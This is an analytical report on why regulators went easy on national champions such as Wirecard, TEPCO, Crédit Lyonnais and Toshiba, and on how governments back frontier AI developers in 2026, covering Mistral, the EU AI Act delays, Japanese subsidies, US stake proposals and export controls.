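Wirecard was a national champion mainly by reputation, since the German state neither chose it nor built it up with subsidies. It began in 1999 by processing payments for gambling and pornography sites. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies, and Chancellor Angela Merkel lobbied for it on a trip to China in 2019, according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021). In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency.

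Supervisors had had five years of warnings about Wirecard. The Financial Times began to question the company's accounts in April 2015, on a free blog. At the time a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined German companies' accounts. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could ask FREP for an examination and take it over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities authority, ESMA, reports that a whistle-blower wrote to FREP in September 2016, while it was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, and that FREP closed the examination three months later, having found no sign of error. FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for any of the next three years.

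On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard staff in Singapore had used forged contracts. Two days later BaFin opened an investigation into possible market manipulation by short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. On 15 February it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, and on 18 February it banned short sales of Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists.

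BaFin acted on the allegations against Wirecard, but much less forcefully than against the company's critics. FREP had about fifteen examiners for the whole country and no power to order a forensic investigation. It told the company of its first findings of error on 26 June 2020, the day after Wirecard filed for insolvency.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held its own inquiry, which ended in June 2021. The fullest account of BaFin's ban on short selling Wirecard shares is in a draft dissenting opinion by three opposition parties, FDP, Linke und Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021). Munich prosecutors had told BaFin, without checking the story, that Wirecard claimed Financial Times staff were trying to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in the criticism, and that Bloomberg wanted €6 million from Wirecard to refuse. The sources were Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, and a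 British drug dealer with a conviction for money laundering. Analysts at the Bundesbank, the central bank, opposed a ban, but their superiors withheld the analysts' opinion after contact with a BaFin director. Investors took the ban as a sign that the authorities trusted Wirecard, which then raised more money.

ESMA judged that BaFin and FREP had enough staff, who were highly skilled, but that FREP should have been more sceptical. BaFin had sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, some of them before acting. ESMA thought this created a risk of political influence but found no concrete evidence of any. Its reviewers could read the reports only on a screen and could not keep copies. They left short selling out of the review, so ESMA did not have to judge its own favourable opinion on the short-selling ban.

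The three opposition parties blamed, among other things, "the longing for a digital national champion", as translated in BloombergQuint's *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal*. They had a political motive, because the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor that year. Scholz's party put more blame on the auditors, EY. Merkel testified that Wirecard had received no special treatment, the Daily Herald reported.

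The testimony is more useful than the parties' conclusions. Jochem Damberg, a banking supervisor at BaFin, told the inquiry that Wirecard's finance chief had phoned to complain about the falling share price. Damberg told BaFin's securities supervisors about the suggestion that hedge funds were responsible. He did not pass on a 2016 memo in which a Bundesbank official summarised the Financial Times's allegations, because he assumed his colleagues already knew about the allegations.

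Germany has since ended the two-tier system and made BaFin alone responsible for checking accounts, with wider powers to investigate. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that ESMA's follow-up review also found new rules on conflicts of interest and on contacts with the government. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *ESMA assesses BaFin reform*, ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more independent of the government. In the criminal case, Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he was a victim of the fraud, a defence the judges called baseless in September 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

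### Tokyo Electric Power

TEPCO also fits the term national champion imperfectly. It was a private company with a regional monopoly on electricity, so it did not have to win customers from foreign rivals. The government championed nuclear power to reduce fuel imports, and TEPCO was the largest company carrying out that policy. METI, the industry ministry, promoted nuclear power and also housed the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

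Japan's parliament, the Diet, then set up the first independent commission of inquiry in its history, the NAIIC (2012). Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ten-metre level of the reactor buildings, but the company did not give NISA that figure until four days before the disaster.

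NISA did not order TEPCO to protect the plant against such a wave. Regulators had long gone easy on the power companies. In the early 1990s an advisory panel on reactor safety asked the companies to draft the explanation of why plants needed to prepare only for short power cuts. In 2000 an American inspector told the ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage to its reactors. Officials took two years to make this public, and in the meantime told TEPCO who the inspector was.

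The commission called the relationship regulatory capture, in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases" (quoted by WSWS, a socialist news site, in 2012). It also condemned TEPCO's "manipulative management culture", as the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a private follow-up inquiry, recalled ten years later. But the chairman's foreword to the English edition described the disaster as "Made in Japan". World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) took this to mean that Japanese culture was responsible rather than any one organisation. That explanation is too broad to be useful, because Tohoku Electric, another Japanese company under the same regulator, had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and the plant survived the same tsunami. The comparison suggests that NISA let each company decide much of its own safety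 margin.

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside METI.

### Crédit Lyonnais

Crédit Lyonnais was a national champion that the French state had owned since 1945. In 1988 the government put Jean-Yves Haberer, a former head of the Treasury, in charge of the bank, and he wanted to build it into a European rival to Deutsche Bank. Its balance sheet roughly doubled in five years. The bank also bought shares in state industrial companies, including the steelmaker Usinor-Sacilor, so the government had its own reasons to welcome the expansion.

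The Treasury, a department of the finance ministry, represented the state, which was the bank's main shareholder. The Treasury's director also sat on the Commission bancaire, the banking supervisor. The same official was therefore responsible both for the value of the state's investment and for deciding whether the bank was taking too much risk.

Some of the risks were easy to see. The bank's Dutch subsidiary had lent more than $1 billion to an Italian financier, Giancarlo Parretti, who bought the film studio MGM in 1990. He could not keep up the payments, and the bank ended up running the studio. The supervisor sent inspectors to parts of the group in the early 1990s, but the bank kept expanding until a slump in property prices made many more of its loans worthless. It lost 6.9 billion francs in 1993 and 12.1 billion in 1994.

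In 1994 a French National Assembly inquiry into Crédit Lyonnais's losses blamed the strategy of the bank's former chairman, Jean-Yves Haberer, and weak internal controls. It also criticised the state for objecting too little as a shareholder and acting too late as a supervisor. Prosecutors later tried to show that officials had knowingly let the bank publish false accounts for 1992, but in 2003 a Paris court acquitted Jean-Claude Trichet, who had been the Treasury's director at the time.

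The rescue cost the state more than 100 billion francs (€15 billion), several times what it spent on Groupe Bull. The European Commission approved the aid in stages, as it did for Bull, but this time it made France sell the bank, and France privatised it in 1999. France later moved the state's shareholdings into a separate agency, still inside the finance ministry. The Treasury's director still attends meetings of the French banking supervisor but no longer votes. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest French banks, which makes their supervision much more independent of the French government.

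### Toshiba

Toshiba was one of the electronics firms that METI's predecessor, MITI, had helped to build computers and chips. It also made nuclear reactors and defence equipment, and was helping to clean up Fukushima. The term "champion" fits it well, although it was a private company with many foreign shareholders.

METI helped Toshiba in an unusual way, by protecting the company's managers from its own investors. In 2015 Toshiba admitted to overstating its profits for years. After its American nuclear business went bankrupt in 2017, it raised ¥600 billion by selling new shares, mostly to foreign funds. Toshiba was strategically important, but its owners had good reasons to distrust its managers. The ministry also helped run the screening of foreign investment in sensitive industries. Japan had just tightened the screening rules when Effissimo, a fund based in Singapore, proposed its own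 candidates for Toshiba's board in 2020.

In March 2021 Toshiba's shareholders voted for an investigation that Effissimo had requested. The three lawyers who carried it out could search Toshiba's email but could not compel ministry officials to testify. They concluded that the 2020 annual meeting had not been fairly managed, and that Toshiba and METI had worked together to stop investors from using their rights at it. Officials had used the screening law to pressure Effissimo. An adviser to METI had also contacted Harvard University's endowment, another large shareholder, which then did not vote.

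METI's minister said the ministry had only done its job of protecting national security, and refused to open an inquiry. National security may well justify keeping reactor and defence technology out of foreign hands, but it hardly explains an effort to influence votes on who should manage Toshiba. A committee that the company later appointed found the conduct unethical but not illegal.

Shareholders voted out the chairman of Toshiba's board two weeks after the lawyers reported, and a group of Japanese investors took the company private in 2023. METI kept both of its roles. The financial regulator, which is not part of METI, had treated Toshiba differently, fining it ¥7.4 billion in 2015 for the false accounts, a record at the time.

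### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Wirecard | TEPCO | Crédit Lyonnais | Toshiba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body both promoted and supervised | Weak evidence | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| National pride | Some | Little | Some | Some, mixed with security |
| Dependence on the firm's expertise | Little | Strong | Little | Little |
| Job prospects | None found | Some | Some | None found |

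The conflict between promoting and supervising firms is the best-supported explanation for the leniency. A NISA official who demanded expensive work on a nuclear plant would have raised the cost of METI's own policy. METI also rotated staff between NISA and the offices that promoted nuclear power, so the official might soon have had to work for people whose plans the demand had obstructed. At Crédit Lyonnais, an early admission of losses would have reduced the value of the state's own shares. The evidence is weakest for Wirecard, because BaFin did not promote companies. It answered to a finance ministry that wanted a strong German financial industry, but nobody has found an instruction from the ministry to go easy on Wirecard.

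National pride is hard to prove because officials seldom write it down. BaFin came close to doing so when it told the finance ministry that the suspects in an earlier investigation, including "Anglo-American" hedge funds, appeared to share a fairly uniform cultural background. The opposition parties read this as prejudice against English-speaking and Jewish critics. BaFin also had a better reason to distrust short sellers. In 2008, an officer of a German shareholders' association had secretly bet on a fall in Wirecard's shares before a colleague attacked the company at its annual meeting. That case justified checking the critics' motives, but people who profit from an accusation can still be right, and Damberg and his colleagues never seriously tested whether these critics' accusations were true.

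NISA's dependence on TEPCO's expertise explains much of its leniency toward the firm. Its officials knew less about the reactors than the engineers they supervised, which fits the form of regulatory capture in which the regulator can't check what the firm tells it. BaFin, by contrast, didn't need rare technical knowledge to check Wirecard's accounts, and outsiders found signs of fraud in public documents. When the Financial Times checked a list of 34 clients for whom one of Wirecard's partners had supposedly handled payments, it found that eight had already ceased trading and fifteen others had never heard of the partner.

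The evidence that officials went easy on firms because of jobs in industry is thinner than the public debate suggests. METI counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at power companies over fifty years, or slightly more than one a year. One of them, a former head of METI's energy agency, had joined TEPCO as an adviser two months before the disaster. The hiring alone does not show that officials went easy on the firm. In France, the bank's chairman had once held the same Treasury post as the official who now oversaw him. For Wirecard, ESMA recommended a waiting period before supervisors take jobs in industry but noted that such moves had not been an issue in the case. It was more worried that some BaFin staff who monitored the market had traded Wirecard securities.

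### Leniency or incompetence

A missed fraud does not prove leniency, because incompetent supervisors miss fraud too. Lenient supervisors' mistakes should mostly favour the firm, whereas incompetent supervisors should also make mistakes that hurt it, and should supervise obscure companies as badly as famous ones.

BaFin's mistakes mostly favoured Wirecard. It took two days to start investigating the short sellers but two weeks to request an examination of the accounts, and it believed a story about bribery that came from Wirecard, the company under suspicion. FREP's examiners were also experienced, with an average of 26 years in the profession.

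However, some of the failures look like ordinary disorganisation. BaFin's accounting team had not seen important newspaper articles about Wirecard, including some that made its share price plunge, and other BaFin teams did not pass on one complaint they received about the company. BaFin treated Wirecard's parent company as a technology firm, so its banking supervisors watched only the group's small bank and saw most of the allegations as someone else's responsibility. BaFin also failed to stop P&R, a container-leasing business that no minister had promoted, which collapsed in 2018 after selling investors about a million containers that did not exist. But BaFin had much less power over P&R than over a listed company.

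ESMA's reviewers did not look at any other company's files, so they could not compare BaFin's handling of Wirecard with its handling of firms without special standing. The best reading of the evidence is probably that BaFin was badly organised and that its trust in a German success story determined whom it doubted.

Incompetence is a weaker explanation in TEPCO's case, because the regulators who asked the company to draft an excuse for a lax rule knew that the rule needed one. But the Diet's commission described a regulator that deferred to the whole electricity industry, so TEPCO's prestige may have made little difference. Bad judgment and bad luck explain more of what happened at Crédit Lyonnais. Privately owned French banks also lost heavily when property prices fell, although none lost nearly as much.

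### What inquiries miss

Governments usually order inquiries only after disasters. Nobody knows how many other firms received equally lenient supervision without anything going wrong, or how many disasters strict supervisors prevented. The four cases therefore show how leniency works, but not how often champions receive it or how much it raises the chance of a disaster.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima disaster, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Japan and judged NISA to be effectively independent of METI's energy agency, even though they could see the same organisational structure that the Diet's commission later condemned.

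In 2017 ESMA assessed how Germany checked company accounts and found that secrecy rules were preventing BaFin and FREP from sharing information efficiently. The problem remained when Wirecard collapsed. Routine reviews like this one are valuable evidence because nobody chose their subjects in response to a scandal, and they can reveal weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

The people who order an inquiry also influence it. Four commissions investigated Fukushima, and *Lessons From Fukushima* says the founders of each suspected the others would be biased. Findings are most convincing when people with opposing interests agree on them. In the Wirecard affair, the parties disagreed about which politicians and auditors to blame, but hardly anyone in the Bundestag defended BaFin's short-selling ban.

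### Whether separating the two roles helped

Japan is the best test, because it moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also barred the regulator's staff from returning to promotional posts, though with exceptions at first. The United States had split its Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason in 1974.

The new Japanese regulator has been much stricter. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, after security failures that included a worker entering the control room on a colleague's identity card. The ban lasted more than two years. In 2024 the regulator refused to let another company restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. A regulator inside METI, as existed before 2011, would have been very unlikely to make either decision.

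The separation can't be the only reason oversight improved, since almost any regulator would have become stricter after three meltdowns. The improvement may also fade. In 2022 it emerged that the regulator's staff had held informal talks with METI about letting reactors run longer than sixty years, before the regulator's commissioners had discussed it publicly. The commissioners approved the new rules the following year by four votes to one.

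Moving a regulator to another building also does not change how it works. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident criticised what it called "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets the company a list of tasks and takes their satisfactory completion as proof that the plant is safe. The alternative is to set a goal, such as preventing harm to residents, and require the company to show how it will meet that goal. The regulator then needs enough expertise to judge whether the company's plan would work.

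American aviation shows what can happen when a supervisor lacks that expertise. In 1996 Congress dealt with the conflict between promoting and supervising aviation by removing the promotion of air travel from the main duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. But the FAA still depended on Boeing for its knowledge of the 737 MAX, and relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient, and blamed regulatory capture.

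Separating promotion from supervision therefore seems worthwhile where one body does both, as METI did with nuclear power. It would have helped less at BaFin, which had no duty to promote Wirecard. BaFin needed its own power to investigate fraud, and supervisors willing to talk to the company's critics. Four people who had studied Wirecard's accounts told the Bundestag that, in their experience, American or British regulators would have talked to such critics.

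## How governments back AI developers in 2026

Mistral AI of France comes closest to being a national champion among the companies that train advanced AI models. The French state indirectly owns part of it, President Emmanuel Macron promotes it, and the armed forces can use its models under a government agreement. The leading American developers are far larger and raise nearly all their money from private investors. The US government has discussed taking shares in them, but in June 2026 it cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's best models and asked OpenAI to delay a launch. Japan has mostly helped several developers at once.

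### Mistral's investors and customers

Mistral started in 2023 and is known for "open-weight" models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (about $24 billion). The company's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round. Other investors included France's public investment bank Bpifrance, the state of Luxembourg, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with private investors.

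Private investors such as Nvidia, BlackRock and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested in Mistral in the same round as the French state investment bank Bpifrance, which suggests that Bpifrance's investment would pass the EU's private-investor test for state aid. France had no comparable private investment to cite when it rescued Bull in 1993.

Mistral also has customers who could easily buy from someone else. It says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, although ASML led its previous funding round, so it isn't a neutral judge of Mistral's products. Mistral has public orders too. In December 2025 France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that opened Mistral's models to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the CEA, the atomic energy commission that develops supercomputers with Bull.

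In February 2025 Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. On 17 November 2026 a moderator at a California conference called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's". Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denied it, saying Macron had been "very helpful" in the same way that the American president promoted American technology. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), an AFP report, also reports that the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen leads the polls for the presidential election in April 2027. Mensch expects support to continue whoever wins. He has an interest in saying so, because he has public customers to keep and a stock-market listing to prepare. The election will be a better test than his denial of whether Mistral's support depends on Macron.

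Mistral's technology still trails that of its American and Chinese competitors. On 6 October 2026 it released Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, reported that the model moved France into third place in the world but found the technical side less spectacular than the publicity. Third place is a modest achievement, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. Six weeks later, AFP still described Mistral as lagging behind its competitors in those countries.

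Mistral says customers want control over their data and models as well as performance. Bull's customers also stayed for reasons other than performance, because leaving meant spending years rewriting their programs. Open weights should make Mistral easier to leave, since a customer can keep running a downloaded model without the company's help. That gives Mistral more reason to keep improving its models than Bull had to improve its mainframes.

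The French government has spent little by comparison. In June 2026 it announced €655 million for all of AI, a sum that Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026) called derisory beside the hundreds of billions the United States was deploying. Mistral's September funding round was more than four times as large. France also bought back Bull in March, but much of the money and equipment for European AI still comes from abroad. Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) puts the American chipmaker Nvidia's planned investment in Europe at almost $10 billion, more than ten times the French plan.

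### How the EU's AI Act changed

Mistral may have gained more from the French government's help with legislation than from the government's money. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to regulate "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products. A proposal from the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council would have required developers of the most powerful models to let testers attack the models before release and let outside auditors examine them afterwards.

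France, Germany and Italy refused on 10 November 2023, and the negotiations stalled. Eight days later they circulated a joint paper that asked for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves and companies that provided high-risk applications to face stricter rules.

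Mistral had opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. The former French digital minister Cédric O, who was close to Macron, ran its relations with the EU. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says O played a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. O and René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, also helped organise an open letter in which about 150 companies criticised the draft law.

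Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" by using their access to the French and German governments and the promise of European champions. The evidence of access is good, but it doesn't prove that the companies changed anyone's mind, and Italy took the same position without a developer of similar standing. A few months earlier, the group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) had instead attributed the reversal to intense lobbying by the big technology companies, naming the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The champion argument probably gave ministers who already disliked the rules a respectable reason to oppose them.

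The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, its term for most foundation models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-weight models below that threshold from much of the paperwork, which suited Mistral, but Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the case when it said that the law largely exempted general-purpose AI.

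American developers benefited from the weaker rules as much as Mistral did, because the Act applies to anyone who sells models in Europe. Softening a law for a national champion usually helps its rivals too, unlike the leniency Wirecard enjoyed, which a regulator can grant to a single company. In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which made the talk of European independence less convincing.

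The next campaign was to delay the Act. In July 2025 Mensch and the heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other companies asked the EU to postpone parts of it for two years. That November France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses, and the European Commission proposed amendments the same week. The Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The amendments are now in force.

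| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, for example for hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

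Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the labelling date. The delays of 12 and 16 months help companies that build or use high-risk applications, from banks to manufacturers, but do much less for developers of general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendments kept the August date for the AI Office's full enforcement powers, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also expanded the office's role and banned some further uses of AI.

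The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so Mistral's supervisor does not answer to the French government. But the Commission also helped create the Scaleup Europe Fund, which now owns part of Mistral. This conflict of interest is much weaker than the one at METI, which both promoted and supervised nuclear power, because a private firm, EQT, manages the fund.

### Japan's computing subsidies

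METI has so far backed several AI developers rather than choosing one champion. In 2024 it started GENIAC, a programme that pays part of what Japanese developers spend on computing power to train models. The ministry selects recipients in rounds, and early recipients included the Tokyo companies Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. This resembles Japan's help for its computer makers in the 1960s, when several firms shared public support and kept competing for customers.

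In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a more concentrated plan. The government would spend about ¥1 trillion over five years to help a new company, backed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others, build a domestic model of about a trillion parameters. This plan is closer to the single national computer company that MITI proposed in 1960 and failed to get. The planned spending is less than half of what the state has already given Rapidus, though Rapidus has to build a factory.

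### American contracts and the proposed stakes

The American government buys from several developers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In June 2026 the White House directed national security agencies to adopt commercial models faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI*. Contracts of this size matter for prestige and influence, but they can't sustain a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

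Government help with infrastructure has mostly consisted of permits and publicity. In January 2025 President Donald Trump joined Altman and others at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of privately financed data centres. Six months later Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and make federal land available. Developers have not obtained a public guarantee for their debts. OpenAI's finance chief suggested one in November 2025 but soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

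Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed a government shareholding to the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026 the talks concerned a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a public fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no interest in joining, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic had held no such talks. The discussions were still at an early stage that month, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress.

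A bill Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would give the public a much larger stake. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, which implies an annual payout of about 5%. At the same rate, OpenAI's proposed stake would bring each American about $6 a year, though other developers' shares would raise the amount. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that some investors thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt, which is understandable given the small payout.

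OpenAI's offer also differs from the French and Japanese deals because OpenAI would give its shares away, whereas Bull and Rapidus received capital in exchange for theirs. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like an attempt to win the administration's favour. The timing supports this, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

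Axios also points out that a stake would give the government an interest in those decisions. The direct financial interest would be trivial relative to the federal budget. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million. The political interest could be much larger. One version of the plan would put the shares into investment accounts for American households, so a president who delayed a model would lower the value of voters' savings.

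The administration has already taken stakes in other industries. In August 2025 it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of the company, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, though chip stocks had risen generally. It later took stakes in nine quantum computing companies. It also has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Some of Trump's allies dislike the approach. After leaving the White House, Sacks warned that it could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

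### When Washington acted against developers

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had previously used such controls on AI hardware but never on a model. AFP says that foreign countries lost access for two weeks, while Tom's Hardware says that the models were unavailable worldwide for most of June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the start of July. OpenAI also postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's Sam Altman not to release it without approval.

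Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has lasted longer. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September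 ruling still stood in mid-November.

A government can coerce a company and still treat it as a national champion. MITI threatened to limit Sumitomo Metal's coal imports in 1965 while helping the steel industry in other ways. But MITI was punishing Sumitomo for rejecting its plan for the industry, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits on military use of its product. A government that saw Anthropic as its champion would hardly have told defence suppliers that the company was a risk to them.

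The export controls may have helped Mistral more than the French AI plan did. They caused alarm in Europe about depending on American technology, and Mensch argued in November that countries need models of their own. An American refusal to sell France a computer in 1965 similarly helped persuade the French government to launch the Plan Calcul.

### Which developers look like champions

| Mark of a champion | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic |
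|---|---|---|---|
| State shareholding | Yes, indirect | Proposed | None |
| Public orders | Yes, including the armed forces | Yes, one of several suppliers | Pentagon contract in 2025, then the designation |
| Promotion by the head of government or state | Strong | Some | Little |
| Protection at home from foreign rivals | Little | Little | Little |
| Lenient treatment | Softer law, but for all developers | No clear sign, and one delayed launch | No, export controls and the designation |
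| Main source of money | Private investors | Private investors | Private investors |

OpenAI is more a potential national champion than an actual one. The president has publicized it and it has offered the government a stake, but the government also buys from its competitors and has held back one of OpenAI's models. Google and Meta fit the term less well, because they earn most of their money from advertising and would remain among the world's largest companies without any government business. Even Mistral has neither a state that covers its losses nor public customers who find it hard to leave, both of which Bull had for years.

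### Does closeness protect a firm or control it?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that talk of an AI race with China shields the leading firms. If losing the race would endanger the country, any rule that slows those firms looks dangerous too. The institute says companies used this reasoning first to resist regulation and then to ask for public help with energy and data centres.

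There is good evidence that politicians reason this way. The White House titled its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* and promised to remove regulations that held the industry back. That year, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. But the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, and a year later the same administration restricted two of the country's leading developers, despite fears reported by Axios that such limits were weakening American companies against China. Race rhetoric gives firms a useful argument, but it has not reliably protected them.

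Others think that closer ties would give governments more control. Deutscher suggests that a stake might allow the White House to regulate the developers' research and sales more actively, and Sanders's bill would give the government voting shares. A 50% holding would bring real power, but 5% would bring very little. In June the government controlled the release of two companies' models without owning a share in either.

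How a government uses its control also matters. The restrictions in June slowed the spread of powerful models, but in the Anthropic case the Pentagon used its power as a customer to oppose limits that the developer wanted. That case should worry people who favour closer ties because they expect stricter safety rules.

Altman offered a partial answer in July 2026, when he proposed that an American-led international forum set the standards for AI. Axios noted that this might let the government invest in developers while playing a smaller part in regulating them. Japan separated similar roles after Fukushima by moving its nuclear regulator out of METI. An American-led forum would be less independent than Japan's regulator, because its most influential member would own shares in the companies subject to its standards.

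## Which outcomes would likely recur with frontier AI developers

Economic theory predicts five outcomes for a protected firm, and lenient supervision is the one most likely to recur with frontier AI developers. Dependence on subsidies is much less likely in the United States, where private companies already spend far more on AI than any government has offered. The situation in Europe and Japan is closer to that of their past national champions, because their AI developers are trying to catch up with foreign leaders and their governments have reasons to rescue them if they fail.

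### AI compared with aircraft, mainframes and chips

| | Aircraft | Mainframes | Advanced chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Billions of dollars per model | High, for research and software | Billions of dollars per factory | Hundreds of billions a year for data centres |
| Product cycle | About twenty years of sales | Several years, but customers keep old software much longer | Two or three years | Months |
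| Rivals | Two main makers | IBM and several much smaller makers | Two or three | Three or four leaders, with others close behind |
| Private capital | Scarce for a newcomer | Scarce in Europe | Plentiful for leaders, scarce for newcomers | Plentiful in America, scarcer elsewhere |
| Customers | Airlines | Businesses and public bodies | Electronics and computing companies | Businesses, consumers and governments |
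| Can outsiders judge quality? | Fairly easily | Yes, but switching is slow | Fairly easily | Easily for everyday tasks, poorly for safety |
| Who bears the harm from failure? | Taxpayers and investors, and passengers if it is unsafe | Taxpayers and customers who can't easily leave | Taxpayers and investors | Investors, and people with no link to the developer if it is unsafe |

Airbus could catch up slowly because airliners change slowly. Seabright thought few other industries worked this way, and that computer hardware and most software did not. Frontier AI has costs like those of aerospace, but its products age even faster than most software. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, notes that developers own land, power supplies and machinery like a steel company, but that nobody has a reliable recipe for a good model and much depends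 on a few researchers who can leave at will. So a patient government is less useful to an AI developer than it was to Airbus. An airliner that arrives two years late can still sell for decades, but a model that late has to compete with several newer generations.

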